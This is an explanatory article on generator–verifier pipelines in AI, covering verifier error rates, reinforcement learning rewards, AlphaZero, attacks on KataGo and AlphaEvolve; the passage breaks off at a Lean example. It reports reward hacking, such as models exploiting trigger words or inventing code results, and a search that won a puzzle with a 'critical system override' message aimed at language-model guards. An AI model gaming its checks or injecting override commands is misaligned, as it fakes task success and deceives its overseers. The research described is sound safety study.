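# Generator–verifier pipelines in AI reasoning: proof checkers, test suites and reward models as acceptance rules

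## How a generator and a verifier work together

A generator–verifier pipeline is a way of getting dependable answers from an undependable source. The generator proposes answers, and the verifier examines each one and returns a verdict (accept or reject) or a score. In current AI systems the generator is usually a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece and can write something different on every run. The verifier might be the rules of a game, a program that checks formal proofs, a set of software tests, or another language model acting as a grader. These pipelines have worked best where the verifier is reliable. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give two examples: programming, where tests can run the code, and mathematics problems with known numerical answers. Elsewhere, it is an open question how likely an accepted answer is to be right.

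Factoring a small number illustrates the roles of generator and verifier. To write 391 as a product of two smaller whole numbers, the generator has to search. Dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 leaves a remainder each time, but dividing by 17 gives exactly 23. The verifier, given the pair 17 and 23, only has to multiply them and check that the result is 391.

The *claim* is that 391 is not a prime number. The *justification* is the pair 17 and 23, which the generator supplies so that the verifier does not have to search for factors. The *specification* describes what counts as an answer, which is two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 391. The *acceptance rule* is the condition the verifier applies, here that the two numbers multiply to 391 and both exceed 1. If the specification omits "both greater than 1", the pair 1 and 391 passes. The multiplication is correct, but the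 pair does not show that 391 is not prime, and the verifier misses the mistake because it does not check the specification itself.

Early AI programs worked this way, under the name "generate and test". DENDRAL, a Stanford project that began in 1965, proposed structures for an unknown molecule, predicted the measurements each would produce in a mass spectrometer, and compared the predictions with the real measurements. A few years later computer scientists gave the idea a precise form in the class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the problem's length, and no certificate passes when the true answer is "no". For example, 17 is a certificate for "Does 391 have a factor between 2 and 20?" because it divides 391. NP describes how the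 work grows as problems get larger, so it does not settle whether a particular language model checks answers better than it produces them, which researchers dispute.

### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier is *sound* if it accepts no wrong proposals, and *complete* if it accepts all the right ones. Accepting a wrong proposal is a *false acceptance* (many papers write "false positive"), and rejecting a right one is a *false rejection* ("false negative").

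To save computation, a verifier for the factoring problem might work out only the last digit of the product and accept if it is 1. It would accept the correct answer, 17 × 23, but also 13 × 27, which is 351. A verifier that compares the proposal, character by character, with the stored answer "17 × 23" never accepts a wrong pair, but it rejects "23 × 17". Real answer checkers also reject correct answers written in a different form. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, gives the example of a string-matching program that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. It also reports an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

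Soundness or completeness alone is trivial to achieve. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses as its weakest baseline a verifier that accepts every candidate, which is complete but filters nothing. A verifier that rejects every candidate is sound but equally useless. Describing a verifier therefore requires both *a*, the chance that it accepts a right answer, and *b*, the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A sound verifier has *b* = 0 and a complete one has *a* = 1.

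Both numbers depend on the generator as well as the verifier. The last-digit check lets through about 3.5% of a generator's wrong pairs if it picks both factors at random from the whole numbers 10 to 29, but all of them if it always proposes 13 × 27.

### Three uses of a verdict

The simplest use of a verifier is to filter finished answers. In rejection sampling, the system draws proposals one at a time and returns the first that the verifier accepts. AlphaCode, a programming system from Google DeepMind, ran its generated programs on test cases and discarded those that failed. Where the verifier gives a score, the usual procedure is *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N proposals, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) credits this method to Charniak and Johnson in 2005 and Cobbe and colleagues in 2021. Best-of-N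 has the practical advantage of using a fixed number of draws, whereas rejection sampling may stop after one draw or after a thousand. A short formula also gives how far best-of-N selection moves a model's outputs from its ordinary ones.

A verifier can also guide a search by scoring partial answers. Suppose a program builds the factors of 391 from their last digits, which must be 1 and 1, 3 and 7, or 9 and 9. If the verifier scores "3 and 7" as hopeless, the program drops the only branch that holds the answer, and more work on the other branches will not recover it. The risk of such a mistake grows with each step. If the verifier is right 95% of the time at each of twenty steps, independently, and one mistake is fatal, the search keeps the correct branch only 36% of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from this problem in language models, where seemingly harmless errors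 in a verifier of partial answers can grow during generation into complete failure under standard methods.

A verifier has its most lasting effect when it supplies the reward in training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the reinforcement learning loop now common for language models. The system samples several answers to the same question, scores each one, and compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

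Say a model gives eight answers to the factoring question, two of them right, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. These numbers determine whether training makes each answer more or less likely, and how strongly. If all eight answers get the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When a mechanical check such as a test suite or a proof checker computes the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). When the reward comes from a reward model, a trained model that stands in for human judges, the method is called reinforcement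 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The loop never checks why an answer scored well. If the wrong answer 13 × 27 scores 1 on the last-digit check, the update makes it more likely, just as it would a right answer. *Reward hacking* means earning the verifier's reward without doing the task as intended. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) treats the training failures that false acceptances cause as a special case of reward hacking. Reward hacking doesn't require intent on the model's part, only a loophole that earns reward and that the model's samples sometimes hit.

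### How many accepted answers are right

Let *p* be the generator's success rate, the chance that a single proposal is right. Each draw then ends in one of three ways. With probability *pa* the proposal is right and the verifier accepts it. With probability (1 − *p*)*b* it is wrong and the verifier accepts it anyway. Otherwise the verifier rejects it. So the share of accepted answers that are right is

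*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

This is Bayes' rule, and Dorner and colleagues derive the same expression as the accuracy of rejection sampling. Here is what it gives for a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, counted over 1,000 proposals:

| Generator's success rate *p* | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
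| 0.9 | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

All three rows use the same verifier but differ in how many proposals are wrong. When 990 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers lets through 99 of them, far more than the 10 right ones. A verifier that looks excellent on problems the generator mostly solves can therefore be nearly useless on problems the generator almost never solves, which are the ones where people most want help.

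Even a crude verifier can improve a generator's results. In *Learn from What We HAVE*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) give a robotics example in which the generator and the verifier are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other. Having the verifier choose between two proposals raises the chance of success from 90% to 97%.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are the odds before checking, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *a*/*b*. The verifier affects the result only through this ratio. In the bottom row of the table, the starting odds are 1 to 99 and the ratio is 9, so the resulting odds are 1 to 11. For nine in ten accepted answers to be right at *p* = 0.01 and *a* = 0.9, the false acceptance rate *b* would have to fall from one in ten to about one in a thousand. Raising *a* from 0.9 to 1 would barely increase the share of accepted answers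 that are right. If *b* is zero, every accepted answer is right however weak the generator is, and false rejections only add time, so long as the verifier accepts some right answers.

That last point depends on the system being able to try again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a case in which software agents repairing real code had only one attempt per problem. Discarding the repairs that a language-model verifier scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded repairs were correct and nothing replaced them.

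### Why drawing again does not help

Drawing new proposals until one passes the verifier raises the chance that something is accepted, but it doesn't make the accepted proposal more likely to be correct. Each draw is independent and has the same probabilities of being correct and accepted, incorrect and accepted, or rejected. If a proposal is correct with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts correct proposals with probability *a* and incorrect ones with probability *b*, then the accepted proposal is correct with probability *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), however many draws it took.

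In the factoring example, there are 400 ordered pairs of numbers from 10 to 29. Sixteen have a product that ends in 1, and two of those are right (17 × 23 and 23 × 17). A system that guesses at random and stops at the first pair to pass the last-digit check is right one time in eight, however many guesses it takes.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer within N draws when the system picks at random among the accepted ones. If each draw is right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*, that chance is (*pa*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^N), where *s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is the total chance that a draw is accepted. With *p* = 0.01, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the result is 5.7% after ten draws, 8.3% after fifty and still 8.3% after five hundred. The chance that at least one draw is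 right rises from about 10% to 40% to 99% over the same range, but the verifier cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones it also accepts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when many researchers hoped that a cheap model with enough attempts could match an expensive one. They used two sets of small Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original unit tests (short checks that run a program on chosen inputs) served as the verifier, and much larger extended test suites were used to judge whether a program was actually correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than the single-attempt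 success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let them match GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each right program 1 point and deducted between 0 and 8 points for a wrong one that passed the tests, with no deduction for computation. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models in the comparison, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. Extra attempts could lower the score because the share of passing programs that were wrong rose as attempts went on. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks get a right answer in the first few draws and leave the pool, so the programs that pass on the twentieth draw come mostly from hard tasks, where *p* is small. The formula applies to each task separately, and averaging over tasks hides the differences between them. The wrong share rose steeply for Llama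 3.1 70B and only mildly for the Code Llama and Command families, and the researchers could not explain why.

Those models are now several generations old, so their specific numbers are out of date. The ceiling still holds because it follows from arithmetic, though later work has changed its context in a few ways.

The ceiling holds for a fixed acceptance rule, but a verifier that gives scores lets the user change the rule by moving the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both *a* and *b*, and if *b* falls faster, the ceiling rises. Dorner and colleagues proved that rejection sampling with an ever stricter threshold and best-of-N with an ever larger N approach the same final accuracy, which depends only on how well the verifier separates right from wrong answers among its highest scores. This is not visible in small trials. On one grade-school arithmetic problem, several verifiers gave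 almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. A score that works well in one subject can also work poorly in another. Iyengar found that picking the answer with the highest combined score from a group of verifiers reached 86–93% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with about 81% from accepting and rejecting answers with language-model judges. On graduate-level science questions, the same score reached about 43%, less than a single call to one judge.

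Iyengar also measured *b* itself. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the chance that a wrong program passed the original tests rose with the model's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the 2024 finding, because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that were accepted. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are closer to right and harder to catch. With success rates invented for illustration, the verifier raises the share of correct programs from 10% to 88% for a weak model with *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.015, and from 90% to 97% for a strong one with *p* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.31. Because *b* changes with the model, an error rate measured on last year's model is a poor estimate of this year's.

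### Errors that repeat

So far *b* has been a single number, as if the verifier accepted every wrong answer with the same probability. That is roughly right for some verifiers but badly wrong for others. The last-digit check, for example, always accepts 13 × 27 and always rejects 13 × 28. A verifier that errs at random and one that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can have the same error rate but behave very differently in use.

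Running the verifier several times on each proposal and taking the majority verdict removes errors that are random. In the bottom row of the table, 8% of accepted answers are right with a single check. That share rises to 26% with three independent checks, 54% with five and 92% with nine. If the verifier repeats the same errors on every check, the share stays at 8% even after nine checks.

Language-model judges fall somewhere in between, depending on the subject. In Iyengar's data from the competition mathematics problems, a third of 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight different judges. Using a majority vote of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and raised the acceptance of right ones by a smaller factor. On the science questions, the judges' errors were more scattered, and nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong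 answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points.

In training the difference is larger still. Rad and colleagues analysed random verifier errors in reinforcement learning and found that the direction of learning depends only on whether *a* exceeds *b*. If it does, right answers become more likely, and noise mainly affects how fast. The model improves even in the table's *p* = 0.01 case, where eleven of every twelve rewards go to wrong answers, because training compares each answer's reward with the average, which is 0.108. A right answer gets 0.9 on average, well above that, and a wrong one gets 0.1, slightly below. The misdirected rewards are spread over many different wrong answers, and none gets enough to become more likely.

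Dorner and colleagues showed that training against a verifier, with the penalty for departing from the original model reduced towards zero, ends at the same accuracy as rejection sampling, which is 8% in this example. Their result differs from that of Rad and colleagues, but both hold because the two analyses make different assumptions about the verifier's errors. Rad and colleagues assume that errors are drawn anew for each sample. Dorner and colleagues assume that each answer has a fixed verdict, so a wrong answer that passes once always passes and earns the same reward as a right one.

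Experiments suggest that training can tolerate some verifier error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP with some of the test results reversed. Each time a question came up, there was a set probability that the results for its whole group of answers would be reversed. At reversal rates up to 20%, the model came within 1 percentage point of one trained on clean rewards, and at 30% within about 2, though with few runs the margins of error were wider than those differences. At 40% and above, performance dropped sharply. Not all models tolerate this much error. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which a Qwen model lost about 4 points on competition mathematics with 40% of questions' rewards flipped, while the performance of a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%. Plesner and colleagues add that their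 noise does not represent a verifier's persistent blind spots.

Egashira and colleagues built such blind spots on purpose. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, a task that let them compare a faulty verifier with a perfect one throughout training. Random errors slowed learning. So did a verifier that consistently rejected right answers in one common format, because the model switched to other formats and kept learning. Consistent false acceptances did more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the true value, nearly every sample was earning a reward by about step 50, and progress stopped. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and levelled off below its potential; Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 64.3%, against 85.6% with clean rewards. When the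 accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write Python-like code that was never run, followed by an invented result. Such a collapse could start from a very low rate of false acceptance, since the initial rate depends only on how often the model happens to produce the trigger before training.

Training against a verifier with a fixed blind spot need not teach a generator to exploit it more. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied wrong programs that MBPP's own tests accepted every time, without anyone having planted the flaw. One group of models trained on those tests and another on a much more thorough set. The group with the weaker tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but the two groups' results on unseen problems differed by only 0.20 points. Most of the wrong programs that earned reward were ones the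 models already wrote before training, and they did not become more common.

The contrast with the planted errors probably arises because the word "python" earned a reward on every question, including those the model could not solve, so each update strengthened the same habit. A wrong program that passes one task's tests earns a reward only on that task, and no more than a correct program in the same group. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the main runs lasted 400 steps. A longer run or a stronger model has more chances to find a trick that works on every task.

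## Games: exact rules and learned position evaluators

Board games provide the clearest example of a verifier, because their rules determine exactly who has won. A short program can recognise checkmate in chess or count the final score in Go, where two players take turns placing black and white stones to surround territory. These checks take almost no compute and require no judgment.

The rules determine a winner only at the end of the game. A game of Go often runs past 200 moves, and the result doesn't show which of them were good. A program could in principle choose a move by playing out every continuation and applying the rules to each, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions. Game programs therefore rely on a second verifier, an evaluator that estimates from an unfinished position who will win. For a long time, chess programmers wrote evaluators by hand, assigning points for material,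 pawn structure and king safety. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, nobody found a hand-written evaluator that worked well for Go, so Go programs had to learn one.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go starting from only the rules. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability *P*(*m*) for each legal move *m*, which indicates the moves worth examining, and a value *v*. The value estimates the result for the player to move, on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. In a game without draws, a value of 0.2 means an estimated 60% chance of winning.

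AlphaZero combines the two outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round starts from the current position and moves down the tree, choosing a move at every step, until it reaches a position the network has not evaluated. The network then estimates that position's value, and the program includes it in the running average for every move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. If the path ends in a finished game, the rules determine the value instead.

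At each step the walk takes the move with the highest total of

*Q*(*m*) + *c* × *P*(*m*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*m*)).

*Q*(*m*) is the average value found so far after move *m*, *N*(*m*) is the number of earlier walks that took it, and *N* is the sum of these counts over all moves from this position. The constant *c* controls how widely the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network suggested but the search has rarely tried.

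Suppose *c* is 1 and a hundred walks have passed through a position with two legal moves:

| Move | *P* | Walks so far | Average value *Q* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.7 × 10/81 = 0.186 |
| B | 0.3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.3 × 10/21 = 0.193 |

The next walk takes B, even though A has the better average, because the search has looked at B much less. Say the walk ends in a position worth −0.4 to the player choosing. B's average falls to 0.029 and its total to 0.166, while A's total is now 0.187, so the following walk goes back to A. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move with the most walks, or picks one at random in proportion to the walks. (AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, uses a similar search over the steps of a proof.)

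The training data come from games that AlphaZero plays against itself, beginning with a network whose parameters are random. Both sides choose their moves by search. At the end, the rules give the result *z*, and every position in the game becomes a training example with two targets. The value should match *z*, and the move probabilities should match π, the shares of walks that the search gave to each move. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training minimises

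(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*m*) log *P*(*m*).

If the network valued a position at 0.6 for one side and that side lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, compared with 0.16 if that side won. The second term trains the network to immediately suggest the moves that the search settled on after many walks, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating the training games. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, which suggests how much a good evaluator can reduce the search needed.

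AlphaZero has two verifiers, the rules of the game, which determine the winner exactly, and a learned value estimate, which can be wrong. The estimate guides nearly every move because few of the search's simulated lines of play reach the end of a game until the game is almost over. Training fits the estimate to results determined by the rules, but only at positions that occur in the training games. A reward model is a similar learned scorer, trained on human preferences instead of game results.

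### Attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how wrong the estimate can be in a program that beats every human. They trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero.

Unlike in ordinary self-play, the adversary learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When its search needed KataGo's reply to a move, it took that reply from KataGo's network, whereas a self-play program assumes that its opponent plays as it does. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal parameters. Because the adversary began with random play and would have lost every game, they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo, moved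 on to stronger ones, and then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first successful attack exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version for computers in which every stone left on the board counts as alive. The adversary secured one corner and scattered hopeless stones through the large area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo got no points for the area because of the scattered stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

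Human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting, so it is fair to doubt that this was a defeat at Go as people play it. The adversary did win under the rules used, but those rules differed slightly from the ones most players have in mind. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the outcome, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

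The second attack is harder to dismiss. Against the patched KataGo, the researchers trained a new adversary with about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. It also works on KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's search per move (positions) | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
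| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary searched only 600 positions per move.

Yet amateurs beat this adversary, which wins by exploiting one fault in KataGo. The fault is visible in KataGo's value estimates. For most of a game that it goes on to lose, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. More search helps because a deeper tree is more likely to contain the capture, but the adversary sets up the capture many moves earlier.

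Other superhuman programs had the same fault, though the unmodified adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and played it without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous handicap.

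### Three defences

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack already under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new networks, and it won with a variation of the same attack in 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when it searched 100,000.

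*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) followed this defence for another year and tested two more. By December 2023 KataGo had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long, but a newly trained adversary still won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The developer then added examples of that attack to the training, and another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring and instead exploits Go's ban on repeating an earlier position. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and the ban then prevents it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 positions per move, though it worked less well against deeper search.

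Their second defence had nine rounds of training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary was trained against the new defender. Every defender learned to beat the adversary it had practised against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 positions per move. But the last adversary still won 42% of its games against the last defender at 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, trained without access to the earlier defenders and with less than 5% of the defender's training computation, won 81% of its games at 512 positions per move.

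The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small local patches, and a large ring is hard to recognise locally. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that instead used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached professional strength but still lost to ring attacks, which left self-play as a likely cause.

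### What self-play tests

Self-play tests the evaluator only on positions that self-play reaches. Training lowers the average of (*z* − *v*)² over those positions, and since both numbers lie between −1 and +1, the squared error for one position is at most 4. If one training position in a million contains a vulnerable ring, getting all of them completely wrong adds at most 0.000004 to the average, which is too little to notice. But if an opponent steers every game towards a ring, the evaluator makes that error in every game. The verifier's error rate depends on who makes the proposals, as it did for the last-digit check and the pair 13 × 27.

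Self-play may also avoid positions that the network misjudges, because both sides use the same network. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the attacker's search finds low values along the moves that lead to its capture and spends few walks on them. Neither side plays the capture, so the rules never correct the estimate. Researchers have proved that idealised forms of self-play converge on unbeatable play, but KataGo's training is evidently far from that ideal.

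The defended networks had trained on many rings and still lost to slightly different ones. Tseng and colleagues point out that amateurs grasp the general idea easily, but the networks seem to have learned something narrower. Adding examples of a problem position therefore does not guarantee that the evaluator handles similar ones. The defences did make attacks require more resources, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make them infeasible. Neither seventeen months of added positions nor nine rounds of the arms race achieved this.

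### Scores in place of rules

Some mathematical problems become one-player games once someone writes a program to score the attempts. The kissing number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In eleven dimensions, the record was 592. A scoring program can place a sphere in each of 593 proposed directions and add up the overlaps. A total of zero would mean that all 593 spheres fit, breaking the record.

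Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, which searches for answers to problems of this type by evolving computer programs. Its predecessor, FunSearch, had already beaten the best known bounds for cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line (*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, 2026). Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

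AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model receives some of the better ones and writes variations, the scorer runs each variation and returns a number, and the best become the starting points for the next round. In the mode the team used most, each program is itself a search method with a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, and is scored by the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of fast checks. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaEvolve doesn't need a learned estimate of how good unfinished work is, because every program produces a finished object to score.

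The score has to reward partial progress. For a puzzle about infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, the team got faster and better results by scoring how far each pair was from touching than by counting the pairs that touched. The distances let the search detect small improvements.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result in 23 of the 67 problems, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest. It found the 593 spheres. Computers round most decimal numbers, so the measured overlap between spheres is rarely exactly zero. The team therefore searched for a total overlap below about 10^−20, small enough for a mathematical argument to show that an exact arrangement exists nearby. More recently, Google DeepMind (2026) has credited AlphaEvolve with better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which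 concern unavoidable patterns in networks.

### Loopholes in the scorer

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found flaws in the scorer instead of solutions. Their most instructive case concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. The problem is to find how few triangles a large graph can have if it contains a given share of all possible lines. Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer. A graph with half of the lines needs no triangles, because they can all be placed by splitting the points into two equal groups and joining each point to every point in the other group. With two thirds of the lines, at least 2/9 of all triples of points must form triangles.

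AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each giving one point on a chart of line share against triangle share. The scorer joined neighbouring points with straight segments and rewarded a smaller area underneath. Soon the area was smaller than Razborov's theorem allows. For line shares between one half and two thirds, the true curve bulges upwards, so a straight segment between two points on it passes below it. At a line share of 60%, for example, the segment gives a triangle share of 13.3%, but no large graph can have less than about 14.2%. AlphaEvolve spaced its graphs to cut off as much of the bulge as possible, and was scored as if it had found graphs that cannot exist.

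The team repaired the scorer by having it use only the upper limits that each graph proves for the minimum triangle share. Removing lines never creates a triangle, so a graph's triangle share is also an upper limit at any smaller share of lines. Adding lines raises the triangle share by at most three times the share of lines added, which gives a limit at larger shares. The new scorer measured the area under these limits. In the example, the two graphs at one half and two thirds now give a limit of 22.2% at the 60% mark, which is above the true minimum. The score could still underrate a set of graphs but never overrate it, and the search converged on Razborov's curve.

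Already knowing the answer made it easier to see that the score was impossible. On an open problem, the same score would have looked like a discovery until somebody examined how the scorer computed it.

Several other loopholes came from approximate arithmetic. In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that does well on an inequality between integrals, which the scorer estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve always produced a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate and got an impossibly high score. If the researchers tried again, they would allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, to rule out such irregularities.

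Another problem was to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Tao recalls in a blog post, *math discovery at scale*, that the first scorer accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Corners placed very close together can pass such a test. The team then divided each corner's error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so that squeezing corners together made the score worse. After that change, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance, but never four. In the touching cylinders problem, two cylinders could be so nearly parallel that rounding errors mattered, so the team required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100.

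The most careful scorer was for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that fits around the corners of a corridor. The scorer divided the object into small cells, moved it in tiny steps and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs. The researchers estimate that the true volume is 1.84. As with the triangles, they let the scorer undervalue good answers so that it would never overvalue one.

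An unexpected score can also mean that the researchers were wrong. On a question about the roots of polynomials, they expected AlphaEvolve to rule out everything beyond a certain boundary, but it kept falling short. They had overlooked a consequence of the condition that the roots sum to zero. Another mathematician later proved the two sharper inequalities that AlphaEvolve's results suggested.

### What the verdict depends on

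A verdict from a game's rules or a learned scorer is useful only if the rules or scorer cover everything that matters. The rules of Go nearly do, except in how they treat stones that cannot avoid capture. In engineering, a single score is rarely enough. For example, when AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, Google DeepMind required the new design to pass separate verification.

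Each attempt also has to be quick and inexpensive to score, which is one reason scorers end up loose. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on a logic puzzle in which three guards, some of them unreliable, answer questions about which door hides $110. Each attempt needed 72 calls to language models playing the guards, so the team used very cheap models. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that logically guarantee the $110, but they earned only $83 on average because the models made mistakes. After further rounds of rewording, it earned the full $110 with a message that announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth. The scorer added up the money correctly, but the winning program no longer solved the puzzle as set. When the scorer is ordinary code, a common compromise is to use a fast, approximate version during the search and a slow, strict one on the results.

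The last condition is coverage, which means that the opponents or test cases must include the ones that matter later. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team using AlphaEvolve asked for a method that works on an *n* × *n* grid for every *n*, but scored programs only where *n* was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for every perfect square, but the one the team then ran on all sizes performed inconsistently on the others. KataGo's self-play had the same gap in coverage, on a much larger scale.

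No finite set of tests can cover infinitely many cases. In *AI as a research partner*, Google Research therefore asks that either a computer confirm correctness without human involvement or an expert certify the result. Georgiev and colleagues needed both when they studied Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces with finitely many points. The scorer could measure AlphaEvolve's constructions only for particular prime numbers, but the team wanted results for infinitely many. In three dimensions, other AI systems wrote a proof and translated it into a form that the Lean proof checker accepted. In four and five dimensions, the proofs were too hard to translate, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

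## The Lean proof checker: what acceptance means and how the checker has failed

Lean, which was used for the final check of the three-dimensional Kakeya proof, is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can verify. For years people found very few ways to make Lean accept a false proof, but in July and August 2026 researchers working with AI models found several.

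### A theorem as a type

In most programming languages, every value has a type. For example, 17 is a whole number and "hello" is a piece of text, and multiplying one by the other is an error. In Lean, each mathematical statement is also a type, and a value of that type is a proof of the statement. To prove a theorem, someone writes an expression, called a *term*, whose type is the theorem. A program checks the proof by working out the term's type and comparing it with the theorem.

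Here is a Lean theorem showing that 391 is not prime, with its proof:

```
theorem not_prime_391 : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 391 :=
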